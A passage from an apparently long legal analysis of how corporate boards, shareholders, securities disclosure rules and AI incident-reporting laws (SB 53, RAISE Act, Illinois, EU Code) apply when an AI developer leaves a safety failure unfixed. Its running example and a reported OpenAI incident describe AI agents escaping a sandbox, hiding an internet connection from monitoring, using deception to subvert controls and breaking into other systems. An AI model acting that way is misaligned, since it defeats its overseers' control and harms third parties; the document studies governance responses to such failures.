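### Why bad faith is hard to prove

The new system did not prevent another accident. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet, slightly injuring eight people. Workers repairing defective rivets had removed four bolts and never put them back. Shareholders sued the board again, and the case went to the same judge.

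The directors won this time when Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly all of these reports were red flags.

Zurn rejected that argument for several reasons. Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce or supply-chain defects that required repairs, and Delaware courts leave such risks to directors' judgment. Others concerned problems that had not contributed to the accident, such as debris left inside aircraft. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing formal notices, but the complaint did not show that the board knew what the notices were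 about.

For a safety committee, the most important part of the ruling concerns "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a production step. A 2023 report to directors showed that incorrect stamping had continued at a steady rate since 2021, and that Boeing's efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn still found no red flag. Management was investigating the causes and retraining staff, and nothing in the reports indicated that the directors needed to act themselves.

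A missed deadline is therefore not enough to prove bad faith. In the case of the escaped model, the board's legal position would depend on what it did next:

- Suppose it hears the engineers, tightens the restriction on hacking tests and grants another 20 days. The directors are probably safe, even if the model escapes again on day 19, because a repair that fails is not normally evidence of bad faith.
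- Suppose it keeps the finding off the agenda for three meetings while the tests continue. This looks much more like conscious disregard, especially if the committee asked for a vote each time.
- Suppose it knows that the tests are illegal and continues because pausing would be expensive. This is the worst position, because directors may not break the law for profit. A court allowed a claim of that kind against the directors of Massey Energy, a coal company accused of flouting mine safety laws.

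To make the second situation as clear as possible, the committee should tell the board exactly what it needs to decide and which law or binding requirement, if any, the failure breaches. Identifying any legal breach is particularly important because of Zurn's distinction between business and legal risk. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its updates to break into thousands of customers' networks. The court dismissed the case because the complaint did not show bad faith, and it doubted that failing to guard against a business risk could normally make directors liable.

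No court has yet decided whether AI safety is as central to a developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an article about companies whose AI systems improve themselves. The article considers it plausible that the safety of such systems is that central, but warns that Delaware's courts have not automatically extended the Blue Bell ruling to software. It advises lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a matter of legal compliance. That is easier now that California requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, because a developer that breaks its own framework may also be breaking the law.

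### How often these claims survive

Most oversight claims fail, although the cases don't provide a reliable failure rate. Zurn's 2026 opinion cites more than ten earlier claims that failed, including suits over cybersecurity at Marriott and compliance at Capital One. Judges dismissing a case naturally cite other dismissals, so this list probably makes shareholder success look rarer than it is. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware Chancery Court finds Boeing board oversight allegations satisfy Caremark standards* calls the claims "extremely difficult" to plead but far from impossible.

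The suits that survive a motion to dismiss often involve repeated warnings about breaches of the law. Stanford Law School describes two from 2020. The audit committee of Kandi Technologies, which makes parts for electric vehicles, failed to act on years of warnings from auditors about irregular transactions. The board of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen ignored years of warning signs, including a Justice Department subpoena, about an illegal business that repackaged cancer drugs. The company paid $885 million in penalties.

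Directors of Meta, a frontier developer, have already faced a claim of this kind. Shareholders accused them of letting the company violate the privacy order that followed its 2011 settlement with the FTC. The case went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day for $190 million. It concerned users' data, not AI models, and the shareholders could point to a specific legal order that the company had allegedly broken. A committee relying on a voluntary promise like the Accord would have a weaker case.

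### How shareholders get the evidence and sue

Before suing, shareholders usually ask to inspect the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, because their complaint must contain specific facts and they can ordinarily obtain documents through the suit only after it survives a motion to dismiss. They need a proper purpose for the inspection, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Both groups of Boeing shareholders used section 220, and Hogan Lovells credits the documents with helping the first group succeed.

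In March 2025, Delaware narrowed this right. Shareholders can now normally see only a fixed list of formal records. The list includes minutes of board and committee meetings, records of decisions, and materials directors received in connection with those decisions, but not ordinary emails. A court can order more if, for instance, the company lacks minutes or a shareholder shows a compelling need for specific documents.

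The form of a finding therefore matters more than it used to. If the committee only emails its finding to the other directors and the board makes no decision, the company could argue that the email is not on the list. The committee can avoid that argument by voting to adopt the finding and recording it in the minutes.

Section 220 lets any director, including committee members, examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position, and go to court if the company refuses. This right is separate from the shareholders' right and would be useful if management withheld the logs needed to check a repair.

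Shareholders with enough evidence can bring a derivative suit, a suit on behalf of the company. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, the shareholders must first either ask it to sue or show that asking would be futile. One way to show futility is to establish that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Suppose a committee of three votes for a stop order and the other six directors on a board of nine vote against it. The shareholders would need a strong claim against five of those six. The court looks at each director separately, so the three who voted for the order could cite the minutes in their defense.

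Shareholders may lose control of even a suit that survives, because the board can appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and recommend settling or ending it. Friedlander had no doubt that Boeing would have appointed one if the two sides had not settled. The case ended in March 2022, almost three and a half years after the first crash.

Shareholders of SpaceX could find it much harder to sue, because the company is incorporated in Texas. A May 2025 Texas law lets listed companies block derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a minimum percentage of the stock, which the company can set as high as 3%. Tesla, which Musk also runs, adopted the 3% limit within days. If SpaceX has the same limit, plaintiffs would need $30 billion of shares for every trillion dollars the company is worth. New York's pension fund, which helped lead the Boeing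 case, owned about 0.2% of Boeing.

Texas also makes shareholders of listed companies prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Consciously ignoring a safety finding might qualify as intentional misconduct. But Texas has far fewer oversight cases than Delaware, so a safety committee at SpaceX would find it harder to tell the board how a court would rule.

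### Whether liability discourages written findings

Directors have a reason not to want a finding that helps shareholders sue. A cautious lawyer might advise the board to take fewer notes, or to keep the safety committee from setting deadlines. Zurn similarly warned that the shareholders' argument in the door plug case could turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

Writing nothing down is also risky, because a board with no system for hearing about safety problems can be liable under the first branch. In the earlier Boeing case, directors with no safety committee failed to get the case against them dismissed, and their insurers paid $237.5 million. In the later case, directors with a long record of safety meetings won. The cases differ in other ways, most obviously in that the earlier board had a fatal crash as a warning, but lawyers immediately noticed the importance of records.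 CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) relays a law firm's reminder to document safety oversight in a form the company can give to shareholders under section 220.

The bigger danger is probably vague findings. Boeing's reports called the stamping problem a "moderate" risk and attached plans for correcting it, which helped the directors in court. Managers at an AI developer could learn to describe every failure this way. A finding is harder to soften if it includes a date and a test that the repair must pass, because a plan doesn't prove that the failure was fixed. The law doesn't require this, though, and a board could satisfy the duty of oversight with much less informative reports.

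### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, must balance shareholders' interests, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. A board that left a dangerous model running without considering the people it might harm could violate this duty, even if the decision was good for profits.

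An informed director with no conflict of interest passes the legal test as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. The duty therefore does more to protect directors who stop work than to punish those who refuse to stop. A shareholder who sued because a pause in hacking tests had cost $200,000 a day would be very unlikely to win.

Shareholders who sue to enforce this balance must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of shares if that is less. When Anthropic listed at a valuation of $2 trillion, $2 million was one millionth of the company, so thousands of investors could probably qualify. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it is worth billions of dollars. Its nonprofit easily meets that threshold, but it would usually find it quicker to replace the directors than to sue them.

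A successful suit would probably end in a court order rather than damages. Unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, failing to balance these interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether directors owe damages. To recover money from them, shareholders would normally have to prove that the directors breached their ordinary duty of oversight.

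## Telling investors at a listed developer

A safety committee at a listed developer may want investors to know that management has left a serious failure unfixed. US law requires a company to disclose a safety problem only when a specific rule calls for it, or when silence would make another of the company's statements misleading. Management prepares the filings, so the committee usually has to persuade somebody else to act. But a director who resigns over the failure can force the company to publish at least part of the dispute.

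### When a safety failure is material

Most disclosure rules cover only material information. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, under a test that the US Supreme Court set in 1976 and applied to share trading in 1988. For an event that may never happen, such as a break-in by an escaped model, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

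The committee makes a similar calculation when it decides whether to pause work, but it counts harm to outsiders in full. Investors care about that harm mainly when it hurts the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Suppose the escaped model did $500 million of damage to another business and the developer paid for all of it. The payment would be 0.025% of the value of a $2 trillion company, and most shareholders would hardly notice.

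If the failure forced the developer to withdraw its main model for 90 days, at a cost of $20 million a day, the total would be $1.8 billion, or about a tenth of the $16.8 billion in revenue that thezvi reports for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. A cost of that size is much more likely to be material.

Materiality depends on more than the amount of money involved. SEC staff warned in 1999 that even a small misstatement can be material, for instance if it conceals an unlawful transaction. A developer that advertises its safety record would also find it harder to argue that investors don't care about a broken safety control. Still, the larger the company, the more damage a failure can do to other people without being material to investors.

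### Regular reports and half-truths

Listed US companies file an annual report and three quarterly ones. The annual report must describe the main risks of owning the shares, and the quarterly reports must update that description if the risks change materially. Management must also discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the business. The annual report must also identify any board committee that oversees cybersecurity risk and explain how the committee learns about threats, but no equivalent rule covers model safety.

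In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors cannot sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over a company's silence alone (a "pure omission"). They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. So the committee's best argument is usually about something the company has already published. If the annual report warns that a model "could" escape its test environment, and one has already escaped through a flaw that hasn't been fixed, the committee can tell the company's lawyers that the warning has become misleading.

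Alphabet settled a claim of this type for $350 million in 2024. In March 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. It fixed the bug but did not disclose it, and Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. After a newspaper revealed the bug, shareholders sued, alleging that Google staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would draw immediate attention from regulators. A federal appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021. Unlike Google, a developer with an unremedied failure could not say that it had fixed the problem.

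Companies must also have procedures for getting important information to the executives who decide what to disclose. First American, a title insurer, broke this rule in 2019. Its security staff had found a vulnerability in January and had not fixed it within the time company policy allowed. When a journalist exposed the problem in May, senior executives made public statements without knowing that their staff had found it months earlier. The SEC fined the company only $487,616, but the facts closely resemble those of a missed safety deadline.

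A committee can notify the lawyers who draft the company's reports of each unremedied failure and its date, without needing a board vote. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify those reports, and they would then find it hard to claim that nobody had told them about the failures.

### What Anthropic and SpaceX told buyers of their shares

The law is stricter about the documents a company uses to sell shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it needed to include. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors are personally liable too, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and believed the document.

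Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Buyers paid about $81 billion relying on that document. A director who knew then of a material, unfixed failure had a strong personal reason to want it included. Section 11 does not help with a failure that the committee discovers later.

Anthropic's warnings to investors were unusually long. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's draft filing, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic told investors that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, and that it might discover some capabilities only after a deployed model had caused a significant incident.

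The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing warned that models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. The company said there could be "no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing catastrophic risks, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

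These warnings all describe what might happen. None identifies a failure that Anthropic had found but not yet fixed, or commits the company to telling investors when a repair is overdue. Commentators disagree about how frank the document is. The Los Angeles Times columnist found the warnings remarkable, while thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

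Anthropic told investors that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, NDTV Profit reports. This warning could help a safety committee, because shareholders who bought after reading it are in a poor position to complain about a stop order. The prospectus is less clear about who can issue such an order. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

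SpaceX's warnings about AI mostly concerned regulators and reputation. The company named the EU's AI Act and the California and New York AI safety laws as risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools, The Jerusalem Post reported.

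SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). SOC could object because the post was public. Investors have no public statement to point to when a failure is recorded only in a committee's minutes.

### Cyber incidents

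Between regular reports, companies announce certain events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days (Weil, *Form 8-K Triggering Events*, 2025). These events include material cybersecurity incidents (Item 1.05) but not safety failures.

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, on or through the company's information systems, that endangers those systems or the information in them. When it adopted its disclosure rule in 2023, it said that accidents can qualify. A break-in by an AI agent to its own developer's servers would therefore probably count.

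If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, its agents' takeover of an internal service would have met the definition. The break-in at Hugging Face is less clear, because most of the danger was to another company's systems. Many other failures fall outside the rule. For example, a model may help a user design a weapon without anyone breaching the developer's systems.

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it happens. If a model escapes on Monday 1 March 2027 and the company decides on Wednesday that the escape is material, it must file by Tuesday 9 March. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but it need not file if it decides that the escape is immaterial. The US Attorney General can also postpone a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and a government worried about a dangerous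 model might want to do that.

Investors may not learn about a missed deadline even from a prompt filing, because the SEC's final rule dropped a proposed requirement that companies report whether they had fixed the problem. The committee can ask for more detail, or for a voluntary report under Item 8.01, which lets a company announce anything it thinks important to shareholders. Management is most likely to agree when it expects the news to get out anyway.

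### The audit committee and the financial auditor

The audit committee oversees financial reporting, so it is a natural ally in an argument about disclosure. Exchange rules also protect its independence more than any other committee's. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from several requirements, and SpaceX says in its *S-1/A* that it intends to use such exemptions. Anthropic has used one to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. The exemptions don't cover the audit committee, although a newly listed company has a year to make all of that committee's members independent. Anthropic has until November 2027.

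Nasdaq's independence test covers a director's employment, family ties and payments from the company, so a director can pass it without knowing anything about AI. Nasdaq also doesn't require a safety committee.

The financial auditor is of limited use. It checks the accounts and the controls over financial reporting, and an escaped model affects neither until it costs the company money. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can estimate it. SpaceX, for instance, had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images from its Grok chatbot, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Before anyone has suffered harm or threatened to sue, the auditor can usually reply, correctly, that the failure is outside the audit. Its duty to report to the SEC under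 Section 10A covers only illegal acts.

### What committee members may not do

A frustrated director would be making a serious mistake by calling a sympathetic fund manager about a safety failure. Directors owe the company confidentiality, and one who passes on a material secret for personal benefit can be liable for insider trading if the recipient trades on it. The SEC's Regulation FD also bars companies, and directors speaking for them, from giving material news to selected investors without publishing it to everyone.

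The regulation exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so an authorized committee can brief a large shareholder or a controlling trust privately. The shareholder then can't trade until the information is public or no longer material, which is why some investors refuse such briefings.

Committee members can't trade on the information either. They should avoid selling shares even for unrelated reasons while a serious finding is unresolved, because directors must report their trades within two business days and the other side would notice. They also need authority to release technical details, which may be trade secrets and could show attackers how to exploit an unrepaired weakness. Different rules protect people who take evidence to the SEC.

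### Resigning over a disagreement

A director can make the dispute public without the board's consent by resigning. Item 5.02 of Form 8-K applies when a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices. It applies only if an executive officer knows about the disagreement. The company then has four business days to file a description of the disagreement and a list of the director's committee positions. If the director has written a letter about the circumstances, the company must file that too.

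In the case of the escaped model, the deadline for a fix is Wednesday 31 March 2027. If a director resigns in writing on Thursday 1 April and gives the missed deadline as the reason, the company must file by Wednesday 7 April. If the director instead cites "personal reasons", the company has to announce little more than the departure.

The company writes the first account, but the departing director has a right of reply. The company must give the director a copy by the day it files, and it must publish any response within two business days of receiving it. These letters are usually labelled *Exhibit 17*. In one, attached to a filing by the biotechnology company ZIVO, a departing director who was also an employee disputed the company's account point by point and claimed that the company had announced the termination before anyone asked for a resignation. That dispute had nothing to do with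 safety, but a safety committee member could correct a misleading account in the same way.

The ZIVO letter also shows what a director gives up by resigning. Its author still had not received the minutes of a board meeting 36 business days after a lawyer first asked for them. A former director also loses the vote and any say in how the committee judges the repair. If two members of a three-person committee support a stop order and one of them resigns, the remaining two are split and can't pass it. The board or the controlling holder may then fill the empty seat with someone more agreeable.

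Directors very rarely leave this way. Woodruff Sawyer cites a study of 3,825 resignations from S&P 500 boards between 2016 and 2024, in which only four disclosed a disagreement. The rarity probably helps a letter attract attention, as recent ones at Harley-Davidson and Kohl's did, but attention doesn't guarantee change. At Harley-Davidson, the departing director's investment firm campaigned against three other directors in 2025, and all three kept their seats.

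Refusing to stand for re-election is often better than resigning immediately, because it triggers the same disclosure but the director can keep the seat, the vote and access to records until the annual meeting, unless a controlling holder intervenes first. Immediate resignation makes more sense when the board has already removed the director from the committee or cut off their access to information. Either way, the letter should give the date of the finding, the missed deadline and the board's response, and leave out anything that would help an attacker. The director should have a personal lawyer check it, because the company's lawyers don't represent the director.

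### Shareholder proposals on AI oversight

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. These proposals are usually advisory, and one about a failure discovered in July may not reach a vote until the following June. They are more useful for strengthening a committee in advance than for enforcing a deadline.

Average support for AI shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The Alphabet proposal in the first row below is the closest to a request for a safety committee.

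| Company and year | Request | Support | Estimated support without the founders' class of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on risks from the data used to train AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Create a worker-oriented AI advisory council | 0.001% | No such class |
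| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether customers use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% | No such class |

The Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The audit committee proposal received 461 million of 12.37 billion votes. If all 8.36 billion votes attached to the ten-vote shares went against it, it received 11.5% of the remaining votes. The Meta figure assumes that the founder's 60.8% of the votes also went against the proposal.

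The audit committee proposal would have failed even without founder control, since nearly nine in ten of the other votes also went against it. Founder control does explain the defeat of a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote, which won 31% in the official count but an estimated 96% when the ten-vote shares are excluded.

The investors behind the audit committee proposal, led by the Canadian shareholder association SHARE (2026), argued that Alphabet's board had eliminated clear accountability for AI's growing risks. The board answered that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once that year, and its three members also make up the audit committee. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have worried about overloading audit committees, and that they hesitate to overrule a board unless somebody identifies a clear problem. A resignation letter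 describing an unremedied failure could alert them to such a problem.

Getting such a proposal onto the ballot may become harder. Under the SEC's existing rules, a company can exclude a repeat proposal for up to three years if it won less than 5% of the vote the first time. Alphabet's audit committee proposal fell below 5% only because the count included the founders' votes. In September 2026, the SEC's chair proposed ending the agency's oversight of the process and leaving it to state officials, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). The SEC had already stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2026 reached a vote.

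Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, agreed to keep the current eligibility thresholds for another year. Its shareholders vote again on the human rights proposal on 8 December 2026. The investors filing it hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, up from $80 million a year earlier, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

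## Safety reports that AI laws require from developers

A developer may also have to report a safety failure to a government. California and the European Union already require reports of some AI incidents, and New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027. These laws cover private developers as well as listed ones, so OpenAI has the same duties as Google.

The laws mostly require developers to report serious harm, which an unremedied failure may not have caused yet. None of them makes a failure reportable just because the developer missed a deadline for fixing it. A safety committee can still use these laws, because the three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety commitments, and the EU expects updates on a reported incident until the developer resolves it.

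### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" developers and have extra duties. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds:

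- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

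A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The escaped model from the earlier example probably fits none of the four categories if it reached the internet and hurt nobody. Even $500 million of damage to another company from a break-in would be well below the property threshold.

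California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four categories but cuts the normal deadline to 72 hours. That period starts when the developer decides that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Unlike a nuclear supplier, which can gain time by delaying its paperwork, a developer therefore cannot gain time by putting off a formal conclusion.

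Illinois followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act also uses the four categories and a 72-hour deadline, but its requirements for published safety frameworks and independent audits do not start until 2028.

California, New York and Illinois all exempt the incident reports from public-records requests. California's emergency office must publish anonymised information about them every year from 1 January 2027, so the first official figures are due within weeks. Official figures start in 2028 for New York and in 2029 for Illinois.

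### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act sets no deadline more specific than "without undue delay".

The specific deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

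Unlike the state laws, the Code also asks signatories to make a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing serious risks. Internal staff and, where appropriate, outsiders should advise that body on whether the company's risk management is adequate. The board must also monitor whether the people managing risk have enough resources.

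Signatories also commit not to develop, release or use a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. A committee could argue that an unremedied failure undermines that judgment, and that the work should stop until the company has judged the risks again. But under the Code, the committee has no power to order a halt and no instruction to contact the AI Office if management refuses.

| Law | In force | Who must report | Reportable incident | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
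|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
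| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of models on the EU market trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless the AI Office exempts them | Serious incidents involving the model | Under the Code: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

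In the three states, these penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalties.

The state fines are small for a large company. California's maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of pausing the hacking tests in the earlier example for five days, or of withdrawing the popular model for 72 minutes. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion.

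Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The three state laws include no power to halt a dangerous model.

### What happens when a repair is late

Suppose the escaped model had also hidden its internet connection from the company's monitoring, and that this was serious enough to qualify as a critical safety incident. If the model escaped on Monday 1 March 2027 and the company understood what had happened the same day, the company would have to report to New York and Illinois by Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March.

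The committee's deadline for the fix is 31 March. The company does not have to send the states another incident report if it misses that deadline. Under all three laws, a developer "may" amend its report when it discovers more, so telling the states about the missed deadline would be optional.

The EU's rules work better here. If the escape counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory of the Code would have to report it by 6 March. Kodama and Chen explain that the signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Reports must cover the root cause and any corrective measures the company has taken or recommended. The first update would be due by 3 April, three days after the missed deadline. To be accurate, it would have to show that the repair was unfinished.

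The company might avoid these updates by declaring the incident resolved once it had shut the model down, even if the flaw that let the model escape remained. A committee can object in writing, citing the test for a fix that it set in its original finding. The updates also depend on the incident being reportable, so they would not help with a flaw nobody has exploited yet.

### Breaking a published safety framework

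The state laws treat a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework differently from a harmful incident. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework even if nobody has been harmed, but SB 53 does not require the developer to report the failure.

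A developer could therefore give repair deadlines legal force through commitments in its framework. For example, it could commit to pausing the affected work whenever a serious failure remains unfixed on the date set by the board's safety committee. If it then failed to pause, it would be breaking state law, and the committee could report a legal violation to the full board, which is much stronger than relying on the Accord.

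SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and New York and Illinois have the same rule. Management would therefore find it difficult to later delete or weaken the promise quietly. The rule doesn't help if the company never made the promise.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how well a large developer is following its framework, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. An executive who received the committee's finding and then told the public that the company was meeting all its safety commitments would find it hard to use that exemption.

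*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

Regular risk summaries could also bring an unremedied failure to a state's attention. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. New York and Illinois have similar requirements.

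A committee can use this by asking for a new risk assessment as soon as a deadline passes. If the assessment covers catastrophic risk from internal use, the company must include it in a summary to the state. The state would normally receive the summary within about three months, even if the failure never caused a reportable incident. But management would write the summary, and the law does not say that it must mention a missed deadline, so the committee should ask to read the summary before it is sent.

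The second is Illinois's annual audit, which starts in 2028. Large developers must hire an independent auditor in which they have no financial interest, and cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the published framework. The company must send a redacted copy of the report to the state within 30 days of receiving it.

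This audit requirement is the only state requirement that would make someone other than the developer describe a broken commitment in a document that reaches the government. But a company that broke its framework in March 2028 might not have to disclose the breach until its auditor finished early in 2029, and the law sets no deadline for the audit. The company can also redact the copy to protect trade secrets or security.

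New York may not need another law to make developers report whether they finished their repairs on time. The RAISE Act lets the new state office consider extra reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. California's annual review of SB 53 is narrower, covering the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

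### Getting the company to file a report

These laws require the company itself to report. A safety committee can insist that management comply, but it does not normally file the report. Filing requires someone with authority to speak for the company, usually an executive or its lawyers.

The committee can still make it hard for management to avoid deciding whether a failure must be reported. Whenever it makes a serious finding, it can ask the general counsel to state in writing, within a day, whether the failure is reportable in each jurisdiction and why. Speed matters most in New York and Illinois, where the committee's written finding could itself give the company enough facts to start the 72-hour reporting period. If management decides not to report, the committee should record who decided and why.

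Management may worry that reporting a serious incident would look like an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has said that it is not one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, although the firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A developer unsure whether an incident qualifies will usually do better to report it, since a confidential report has little downside and failing to report a qualifying incident can bring a fine.

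### The Hugging Face incident as a test

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The wording of the law makes that conclusion understandable. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the attack, and its known damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for reporting was that the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls, but the state would also have needed evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also have argued that the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, though the test was not designed to elicit deception, which weakens that argument.

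KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* presents the episode as evidence of a gap in SB 53. The new laws in New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines, but they use the same definition of a reportable incident, so they would not have required a report either.

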